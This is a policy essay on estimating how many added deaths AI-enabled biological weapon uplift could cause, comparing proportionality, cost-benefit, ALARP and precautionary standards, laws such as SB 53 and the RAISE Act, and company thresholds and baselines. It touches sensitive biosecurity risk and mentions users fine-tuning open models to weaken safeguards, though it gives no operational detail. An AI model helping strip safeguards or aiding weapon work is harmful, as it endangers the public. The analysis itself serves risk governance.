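# Proportionality and Counterfactual Casualty Estimates in Assessing AI-Enabled Biological Weapon Uplift

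## What is being estimated, and for what decision

Biological weapon uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin. It is always measured against a stated comparison, such as what the same person could do with a search engine. Most of the concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some is about biological design tools, which are more specialised systems that predict or propose proteins and genetic sequences. Scientists use both for legitimate work. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a RAND interview, the biologist Steph Guerra includes faster discovery of therapies and cures for cancer and Alzheimer's among the gains she hopes for.

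Restricting these systems therefore has drawbacks, and the usual justification is that fewer people will die in biological attacks. Nobody can observe how many fewer, because that would require comparing the same years with and without the AI system.

### A release decision

Take a developer that has just finished training a language model. Its tests suggest that people with little background in biology do better on biological problems when they have the model to hand. The developer now has four options:

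- It can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it.
- It can keep the weights to itself and offer the model to the public with filters that block dangerous biological requests.
- It can limit access to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.
- It can decline to release the model at all.

Real developers work from similar lists. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* has five options, from internal deployment to open release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that a model's openness should depend, tier by tier, on demonstrated safety. Vetted access already exists too. A 2026 British government announcement, reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will get "trusted access" to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

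Reflection AI took the first option in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies its first open-weight model and rates the model's biological risk as "Limited". The company defines that rating as no material shift in the balance between offence and defence, and no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. A model that is very good at biology could still add little risk if people can already download others that are just as good.

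### Why a test score does not settle the choice

High scores are common. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, examined pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models beat every human expert score on SecureBio's static tests, which measure knowledge. Their results on tasks that required them to act as agents were strong but less conclusive.

A score of this kind describes the model on its own, but the developer needs to know what a person can do with it. In a February 2026 study of novices, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues wrote that despite models' rising scores, it was unclear whether novices do better with them than with the internet alone. Researchers can study that directly by giving some people the model and others only the internet. But the participants are volunteers doing set tasks,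 and an attacker may face entirely different difficulties. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic says it is "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift."

Marginal risk also depends on what other models are available. Meta tested its Code World Model against three other open models, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that it performed at or below their level on biology, but acknowledges that the tests do not cover every relevant ability. On this evidence, the marginal risk looks small. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that reasoning but cautions that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm will follow, because users can later fine-tune an open model (train it further on their own data) and weaken its protections. Comparisons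 between developers are even less reliable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds their evaluations hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

Suppose a good study found that a model enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding laboratory task. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks how much more likely a major epidemic would then be. We cannot work that out from the study alone, because it also depends on how many people would try, what else stands in their way and how many would die if they succeeded.

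### The basic formula

These missing quantities fit into one expression:

**added expected deaths = (attempts × chance of success × deaths per success) with AI − (attempts × chance of success × deaths per success) without AI**

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for cyber and biological misuse, and adds up the results across different kinds of attack. The second product is the counterfactual baseline, which is the situation without the AI system or without the decision under review.

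Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI there are two attempts a year worldwide, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths are then 2 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 20 a year. If with the AI system there are three attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a success kills 1,500 people, expected deaths are 3 × 0.02 × 1,500, or 90 a year. The system therefore adds 70 expected deaths a year.

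"Expected" has its statistical meaning here, which is the sum over possible outcomes of probability times deaths. Without AI, an attack succeeds about once in fifty years, so a typical half-century has forty-nine years with no deaths and one year with 1,000. That averages 20 deaths a year, though no single year in this example would have 20. With AI, an attack succeeds about once in seventeen years. In either case, a decade could easily pass without a successful attack.

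The estimate also depends heavily on inputs that have nothing to do with the model and could change without affecting the developer's test results. If the baseline were one attempt in fifty years instead of two a year, and AI changed everything in the same proportions, the system would add 0.7 expected deaths a year instead of 70. If there were still two attempts a year but a baseline success killed a million people, the system would add 70,000 expected deaths a year.

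The release options enter through the "with AI" side. Anterola and colleagues handle them with a multiplier for exposure. They set it at 1 for public access through a programming interface, put it below 1 for gated access, and allow it to exceed 1 for open weights, which users can copy and strip of their safeguards. Suppose the 70 added deaths belong to the release with filters. A multiplier of 2 for open weights would make that 140, a multiplier of 0.1 for vetted access would make it 7, and withholding the model would make it zero. (The multiplier has to act on the added deaths only, since a model that nobody can use leaves the 20 baseline deaths where they were.)

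The developer can now assess proportionality, which requires that a restriction suit its aim, go no further than needed, and impose no greater burden than the harm it prevents justifies. In the example, moving from filters to vetted access prevents 63 expected deaths a year. Withholding the model altogether prevents another 7 but denies it to every vetted scientist. Someone could reasonably support the first step and reject the second, a choice that a single total for "the risk of the model" would have hidden.

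Researchers disagree about how far the formula can be filled in with real numbers. Anterola and colleagues find the biological evidence too limited to support a quantitative threshold and assign no values to attempts or harm. Righetti assigns values to both and estimates about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year for one hypothetical level of AI assistance, with a very wide range around that figure.

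### Three ways AI could raise the total

The formula has three factors, so an AI system can add deaths by increasing the number of attempts, the share that succeed or the deaths per success. The table breaks down the invented example.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | – |
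| More attempts only | 3 | 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| More successes only | 2 | 2% | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| More deaths per success only | 2 | 1% | 1,500 | 30 | 10 |
| All three | 3 | 2% | 1,500 | 90 | 70 |

The separate effects of the three changes sum to 40 expected deaths, but the changes add 70 when they occur together because their effects multiply. An assessor who studies one factor and holds the rest fixed will understate the total if AI changes several at once.

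The number of attempts depends on motive as much as ability. Someone who tries only because a chatbot makes the project look feasible adds an attempt, even if the chatbot is wrong and the attempt fails. Someone who would have tried anyway but now has better odds is counted under chance of success. Someone who would otherwise have attacked with a gun is harder to classify. He adds a biological attempt, but the deaths he would have caused by shooting belong in the baseline, and a careful count would subtract them.

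Anterola and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into stages and multiplying the chances of getting through each one, given success at the earlier stages. If an attack had two stages, with chances of 50% and 2%, 1% of attempts would succeed. An AI system that made the first stage certain would show a large effect in any test of that stage, but it would raise overall success only from 1% to 2%. To raise it further, the system would also have to help with the second stage.

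AI might also reduce the number of deaths per successful attack by helping to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, which are among the British lab's announced aims. An estimate that includes only AI's help to attackers is therefore a gross figure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this about their own cyber model, which sets the benefit to defenders at zero.

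### Wider access and a higher ceiling

A second distinction applies across all three factors. An AI system might let many more people do what experts can already do, or it might extend what experts can do. Righetti calls the first the proliferation of known skills and the second novel risk, an increase in what the most skilled people can achieve. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears both that AI will lend intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people" and that it will let experts cause destruction on a larger scale than before.

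Wider access raises risk by increasing the number of people able to attack. Suppose that 100,000 people have some dangerous skill, and that one in ten million of them would use it to attack in any given year. That makes one attempt a century. If AI raises the number with the skill to a million, and the newcomers are equally inclined to attack, there is one attempt a decade, though the worst attack anyone could mount is the same as before. The assumption about inclination is the weak point of this estimate. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet attacks are extremely rare, so skill alone clearly does not lead people to attack. No one knows whether people who acquire the skill from a chatbot resemble those who spent years in a laboratory.

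A higher ceiling involves far fewer people and mainly increases deaths per success, though it can also improve an expert's odds. Biological design tools belong in this category for now. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure tool, and understood little of the output. That barrier may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run such tools for users and explain the results in ordinary language. The same product would then provide both kinds of help.

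Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A little evidence from actual use supports this view. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The company described five cases, and the users in all five were scientists (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). Five cases from one company's monitoring cannot show which group is more dangerous, and research that could support a weapon does not prove that anybody wanted one.

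The distinction matters for the developer with four options because its tests were about novices. They provide evidence about wider access but almost none about the ceiling. Vetted access would keep out most novices but let in trained scientists, the people for whom a higher ceiling matters. GovAI finds that evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary public release. Righetti's estimate mostly concerns the spread of known skills, so he suggests reading it as a lower bound on total biological risk.

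### A thin record, and the people who have to judge it

There are few past attacks against which to calibrate these estimates. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, whereas analysts of cyberattacks have a huge sample of successes and failures. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether attackers have been held back by lack of knowledge, lack of interest, or something else. An AI system that supplies knowledge matters a great deal if the obstacle is lack of knowledge, and much less if it is lack of interest. Anthropic says its understanding of who the threat actors are is limited partly because governments keep some of what they know secret. Homeland Security Newswire's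 *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. The past is also an unreliable guide to what would happen today without AI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* observes that the cost and expertise needed for such weapons have been falling for nearly a century, so the baseline would be changing even if language models did not exist.

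Several kinds of assessor use this record. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI test their own models and decide whether to release them. Government bodies, including the EU AI Office, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run or commission tests, and the EU office also oversees compliance with a law. Outside research groups do much of the technical work. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI that also includes SaferAI and GovAI. RAND does related work in the United States. Legislators in Brussels, California and New York have written duties to manage catastrophic risk into law. Their task is in one respect the hardest, because they have to set rules for models that nobody has built yet,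 while a developer can at least test the model it has.

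## The standard a proportionality judgement applies

Even with an estimate of added deaths, the developer in the invented example needs a rule for deciding whether preventing 63 expected deaths a year justifies vetted access, and whether preventing another 7 justifies withholding the model. Proportionality is one rule. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and dangerous cargo often use others, which can lead to a different decision from the same numbers.

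### The three-part test

Proportionality comes from constitutional and administrative law. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union, among others, use it to review measures that limit people's rights or freedoms. The details differ, but judges generally make three checks in order, each of which needs a different estimate of harm: whether the measure is suitable, whether it is necessary, and whether its burden is balanced by its benefit.

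A restriction is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. The assessor only needs to know whether the restriction lowers expected deaths, not by how much. Some restrictions fail even this test. If attackers could get the same help from another model, withholding this one might save nobody, while scientists would still lose a useful tool.

A restriction is necessary if no less burdensome measure would work equally well, so the assessor needs an estimate for each realistic alternative. In the example, vetted access leaves 7 added deaths a year. It would be unnecessary if better filters could achieve the same figure while keeping the model open to everyone. The developer's existing filters leave 70, so vetted access passes the necessity test. Withholding the model also passes, because no milder measure reduces the figure to zero. When each stricter option prevents a few more deaths than the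 one before, the test rules out very few of them, and the choice depends mostly on the last check.

To judge balance, the assessor needs to know the size of the effect compared with the next mildest option. Withholding the model would prevent 70 deaths, but vetted access would prevent 63 of them, so only 7 count in favour of withholding it. The assessor also needs some account of the burden, which here is mostly what vetted scientists would lose, though a court does not have to express that loss in money.

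Judging balance therefore requires a much more precise estimate than judging suitability. Suppose an assessor thinks that withholding the model would prevent between 0.07 and 700 deaths a year. That range is enough to establish suitability but far too wide to establish balance, because a burden that seems reasonable for preventing 700 deaths a year may seem excessive for preventing one death every fourteen years.

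(In the law of war, proportionality is a different rule: it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, so it limits the harm from an attack rather than the burden of a protective measure.)

### Cost-benefit analysis, "reasonably practicable" and precaution

A cost-benefit analyst converts benefits and costs into a common unit, usually money, and recommends any step whose benefits exceed its costs. The analyst needs the same estimate of deaths as the balance check, plus a value for each death prevented. Cost-benefit analysis has a single break-even point, whereas a judge applying proportionality usually allows the decision-maker some latitude and may give a right more weight than its market value. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes that the choice between such standards can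 reflect an ethical viewpoint, such as one based on utility, fairness or human rights, and that people rarely make this viewpoint explicit.

Safety engineers often require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and has since spread to the nuclear, aerospace and maritime industries. It typically works with two limits:

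- Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce.
- Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.
- Below the lower limit, the operator need do no more.

In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

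The word "grossly" makes ALARP more demanding than a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that withholding the model would cost society three times the value that an analyst puts on the 7 deaths it prevents. A cost-benefit analysis would reject withholding it, but the developer might still have to do so under ALARP, because three times the benefit may not count as gross. It is unclear how large a multiple would count, and Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the rule vague, excessively risk-averse and bad for innovation.

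The tilt towards safety may also not suit AI. ALARP grew up around employers and plant operators, who profit from a hazard and pay for the safeguards themselves. Much of the burden of restricting a model falls on outsiders, such as scientists who cannot use it, and some people may die because a treatment was delayed. Those possible deaths make it harder to defend a rule that strongly favours spending more on safety.

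The precautionary principle applies when the estimate is missing or poor. It holds, broadly, that decision-makers should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a version of it. Companies that sign the Code recognise the principle's importance, particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. The Code applies the principle only modestly, by expecting signatories to consider where adoption and research trends are heading when they identify risks.

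The precautionary principle relies least on a casualty estimate, because a plausible route to serious harm can be enough to justify a restriction. That is useful for biological attacks, where there are few past cases, but the principle sets no limit on how strict the restrictions can be. If a plausible catastrophe justifies limiting a model to vetted users, it also justifies withholding that model and the next one. Restrictions can also have serious and uncertain consequences, and the principle gives no way to decide which uncertainty matters more. It works better as a reason to act before the evidence is complete than as a guide to how much to restrict.

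### What the laws require

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. For the biological part of the definition, the incident must involve the model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon.

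The figure of 50 counts deaths and serious injuries together. It sets a minimum severity rather than a limit on expected deaths, because the definition specifies no probability beyond the words "foreseeable and material". As a result, a model that adds fewer expected deaths can meet the definition when one that adds more does not. A model that creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 60 people adds 0.6 expected deaths a year and could meet the definition. A model that contributes every year to ten separate attacks that kill 40 people each adds 400 and would not meet it, provided that nobody else was seriously injured and the damage stayed below $1 billion. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The enacted definition includes no derivation of its lower figure.

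An exclusion sets the counterfactual. Information from a frontier model does not count if the public can already find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained, general-purpose model behind chatbots. The baseline is therefore a world with libraries and search engines but no chatbots. A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a competitor's chatbot that would have provided it. The exclusion covers only information, so it is less clear whether it would protect a model that applies public facts to one user's particular problem. That kind of help is a large part of what people worry about.

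SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The law does not prohibit anyone from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. It mentions proportionality only in its findings, where the legislature hopes that developers will take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". In practice, the law leaves the proportionality judgement to each developer.

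The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same exclusion for public information and the same finding about proportional care as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

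MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the earlier New York bill, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model if the developer determined that it created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a developer would have had to weigh it against something before each release, and perhaps defend the result. The amended act instead relies on published frameworks, incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

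The EU's Code of Practice helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains, although the act's own obligations are binding. The Code's recital on proportionality states that risk assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks, especially in how much detail companies put into their documents and reports. This kind of proportionality concerns effort, so developers should do more work for riskier models. A developer could meet this standard completely and still impose a restriction that fails the three-part test, for example by shutting out every biologist to prevent a very small harm.

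Another recital is closer to the necessity check. In it, signatories recognise the value of targeted methods, and the Code gives the example of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". They also recognise that a company advances the state of the art when it achieves equal safety by more efficient means. Both statements lend some support to choosing the mildest measure that works, but neither obliges a developer to do so.

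The European Commission's Code also goes further than the American laws in requiring an estimate. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must model each systemic risk, estimate it and decide whether it is acceptable. They must justify the criteria they use, describe the safeguards for each tier of risk, and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. They can give this last estimate as a range or a probability distribution. Each company proposes its own acceptable level of risk, but the AI Office can see the company's framework, so someone outside the company could at least read a weak justification.

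### How companies word their thresholds

All these rules rely on a framework that is largely a list of capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They could define these by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and the leading developers have mostly chosen capability.

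Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to the formula for expected deaths. Its September 2025 cyber level applies to a model that provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) used almost the same phrase that month for a new level on harmful manipulation. "Additional" implies a baseline, which Anterola and colleagues identify in the cyber level as the situation without generative AI. "Expected" implies that someone has multiplied harms by their probabilities. But the company gives no probability and no figure for the harm, so "severe" could mean a hundred deaths or a million.

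OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what a model can do, without a counterfactual comparison. A model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and develop serious new exploits in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. The company had put off defining one and then dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, because an ability may add little expected harm.

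The table compares the wording of the companies' cyber levels with the laws. A company may word its biological levels differently, so the comparison shows drafting styles rather than each company's position on biology.

| Text | Baseline | Probability | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Information available from sources other than foundation models | None ("foreseeable and material") | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident |
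| EU Code of Practice | Left to each signatory | Left to each signatory | Left to each signatory |
| Google DeepMind, cyber level (2025) | The situation without generative AI | None, though "expected" implies one | None ("severe scale") |
| OpenAI, High and Critical cyber levels | None | None | None |

After a model reaches a threshold, the company still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) calls proportionality "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk enough, and describes the aim as balancing safety with innovation. For misuse, the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it is deploying the model, and how often similar events have happened and how severe they were. It also considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are, which adds a second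 baseline. A model could reach a critical level because it adds a lot compared with a world without generative AI, and the company could still accept the risk because similar models are already available.

The same version adds "tracked" levels, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for significant risks that fall short of critical. The company applies proportionate safeguards at these levels and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A Substack review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

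That criticism applies across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. The reviewers think companies should express this as a probability and a severity. The companies' thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise.

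The reviewers adapted their criteria from a risk-management scheme that some of them had helped design. The scheme is based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low marks partly reflect how new the field is. The reviewers also graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their documents since. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies could do better.

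Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine it or notice when it loosens. Outsiders therefore have no standard for judging whether vetted access was a proportionate response to a model.

### Should acceptable risk be a number?

Koessler and colleagues, then all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose to fill this gap with risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum number of added expected deaths a year. They want companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would use training compute, which triggers obligations in California, New York and the EU, only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

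To illustrate the middle step with the invented example, suppose a regulator sets the limit at 10 expected deaths a year above the baseline of 20. If AI affects only the chance of success, added deaths reach the limit when that chance rises from 1% to 1.5%, because 2 × 0.015 × 1,000 is 30. The capability threshold should then be the level of ability that would raise an attacker's chance of success to 1.5%. The developer tests each model for that ability and does not have to estimate deaths again.

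Setting a limit on risk, measured in deaths, has several advantages over choosing a capability threshold by intuition. The public cares about deaths, and a test score is only a proxy for them. A common unit also lets a company compare risks, rather than spend heavily on a small cyber risk and neglect a larger biological one. If a company sets the limit in advance, it is harder to decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable all along. A regulator who sets the limit can let companies find the cheapest way to stay below it. Koessler and colleagues also criticise practice in 2024, when companies seemed to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe but not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

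Their main objection to their own proposal is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. If the baseline in the example were one attempt every fifty years instead of two a year, the chance of success would have to reach 51%, rather than 1.5%, before AI added 10 deaths. The information needed to narrow the estimates is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack.

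A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The inputs are so uncertain that a developer could get below almost any limit by choosing the optimistic end of each range, and the result would still look rigorous. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies assign different stages of an attack to different assessors so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. Dividing the stages would help against deliberate manipulation but less against a shared bias, because the errors multiply if every assessor's estimate is slightly low.

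Choosing the number is also hard. Many regulators copy one from another industry, but the available numbers lead to different conclusions. A common limit on individual risk is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The 70 added deaths in the example, spread over about eight billion people, are a risk of less than one in 100 million, far below that limit. Even Righetti's estimate of about 12,000 added deaths a year is a risk of roughly 1.5 in a million, only just above it.

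Limits on large accidents lead to the opposite conclusion. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the British authorities considered an accident killing 1,000 people in the transport of dangerous substances unacceptable if its yearly probability was above 1 in 10,000. The Swiss authorities set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. In the example, AI raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people from about 2% to about 6%. That increase is some 400 times the British limit and 40 million times the Swiss one. A technology used all over the world might deserve a looser limit than one country's tunnels, but hardly one that much looser. The individual limit seems the wrong one to copy here, because the concern is rare events that kill many people at once, and averaging the risk over the world's population hides them.

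A limit measured over twelve months would fit a company's business year but could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit should apply to the absolute increase in risk, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. A limit that covers only biological attacks should be stricter than one that covers every danger from AI, because it accounts for only part of the total risk society is prepared to accept.

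Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a developer to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically blocking a release. That seems right for biology. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues attempted the middle step for cyber risk, where the evidence is better, and even there could offer only illustrative figures. But the difficulty of choosing a number is a weaker objection than it first appears, because a developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk. Writing that level down, even as a wide range, lets other people dispute it.

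Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define acceptable risk, because the public bears the consequences. The laws in California and New York specify how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but they let developers decide how much risk of such harm to accept. The developer therefore both estimates the risk and judges whether the estimate is low enough.

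## Choosing what to compare the AI system with

A developer estimating how many deaths a model would add has to choose what to compare the model with. The estimate can be high compared with a search engine and close to zero compared with the chatbots already on the market, and both results can be correct. The useful baseline is what would happen if the decision-maker chose differently, so it depends on who is deciding and what they can change.

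### Five candidate baselines

A world without generative AI is a suitable baseline for decisions about the technology as a whole. A health ministry might use it to decide how much more to spend on detecting outbreaks because chatbots exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also starts there, first estimating the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI and then estimating how much AI adds. But if a developer withholds one model, attackers can still use other chatbots. A developer that uses this baseline for a release decision will count help that attackers could get from those chatbots, and so overstate the deaths that withholding the model would prevent.

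An internet-only baseline usually compares a person who has the model with a person who has only a search engine, rather than comparing the world with and without the model's release. Studies of how much AI helps with weapons typically make this comparison, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is useful for judging whether a model offers more than public information does, which is roughly the test in California's law. It is a poor guide to whether a release would matter, because a real attacker can use a rival chatbot and a trial's control group cannot.

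For a developer deciding alone whether to release a model, the natural baseline is the set of models already available. The developer should check that those models will stay available, since a company can withdraw or patch its own chatbot but nobody can recall open weights. This baseline is misleading for a regulator with power over several models, because it treats the harm from existing models as fixed even though the regulator could reduce it.

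Comparing a model with a safeguarded version of itself helps a developer choose between ways of releasing it. In the opening example, the model added 70 expected deaths a year with filters and 140 with open weights, so publishing the weights adds 70. A developer that used this baseline to decide whether to release the model at all would miss the 70 expected deaths a year that the model adds even with filters.

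Finally, the developer can compare the release with the world it expects in a year. This comparison matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing weights, or slow to take effect, such as passing a law. If an equally capable open model will arrive in ten months, withholding this one prevents at most about ten months of harm. But that harm still counts, and the forecast may depend on the decision. If every developer releases now because it expects the others to release within a year, their releases will make the forecast come true.

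Companies use different baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) collects excerpts from their frameworks. In these excerpts, Amazon compares its models with public research and tools "such as internet search", while Microsoft also includes open-weight models that are currently available. Amazon could therefore report a large effect and Microsoft a small one for models of equal ability.

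### The marginal-risk argument for open models

The choice of baseline became a central issue in the debate about open models. Critics pointed out that developers cannot monitor or recall a model after publishing its weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that this does not establish how much risk an open model adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model might give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but that information might already be online.

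They proposed that anyone assessing a type of misuse should work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

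Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps. Six were incomplete, including the one on biosecurity. They concluded that the studies could not show an increase in risk by themselves, not that the studies were wrong. Their method did not always favour openness. In their preliminary analyses, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a considerable amount in fake sexual images of real people.

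For biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. Those studies predate the model scores that SecureBio reported in 2026, which were higher than experts' scores. Even in 2024, the lack of evidence for marginal risk did not show that the risk was low, and Kapoor and colleagues recognised this when they called the research insufficient to characterise it. Their method is still useful, and it also applies to closed models. They warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without checking whether its safeguards work.

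The paper acknowledges that its framework cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of not releasing a model. It also leaves out unknown kinds of misuse and does not make developers coordinate.

Later writers have mostly kept the concept but tried to limit its use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new language model with existing ones can be valuable, but warns that total risk could grow exponentially if every developer made this comparison. It particularly objects to judging an open model against the developer's previous open release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would instead vary the scrutiny by model, with the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release for open models that exceed the best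 closed ones.

A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, rejects marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its example is a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. The example is weaker than it looks because, under a marginal-risk analysis, a second such laboratory would be almost as unacceptable as the first. If each had an independent 1% chance, the two together would have a 1.99% chance, so the second would add 0.99 percentage points. Marginal risk only excuses a new system if the harm it causes would have happened anyway, which is much more plausible for two chatbots that could help the same attacker than for two laboratories that could each have an accident.

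### Two models that could help the same attacker

Suppose that, without AI, there is a 2% chance each year of a successful biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Two companies have each built a model. Either model alone would raise the chance to 2.4%, an increase of 0.4 percentage points. Both together would raise it to 2.5%, an increase of only 0.5 points, because most attackers who could get help from one model could get the same help from the other.

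Now suppose both models are available, and each company asks what would happen if it withdrew its own. The chance would fall from 2.5% to 2.4%, so each company correctly reports that its model adds 0.1 points, or one expected death a year. Together, the two reports account for 0.2 of the 0.5 points, or two of the five expected deaths.

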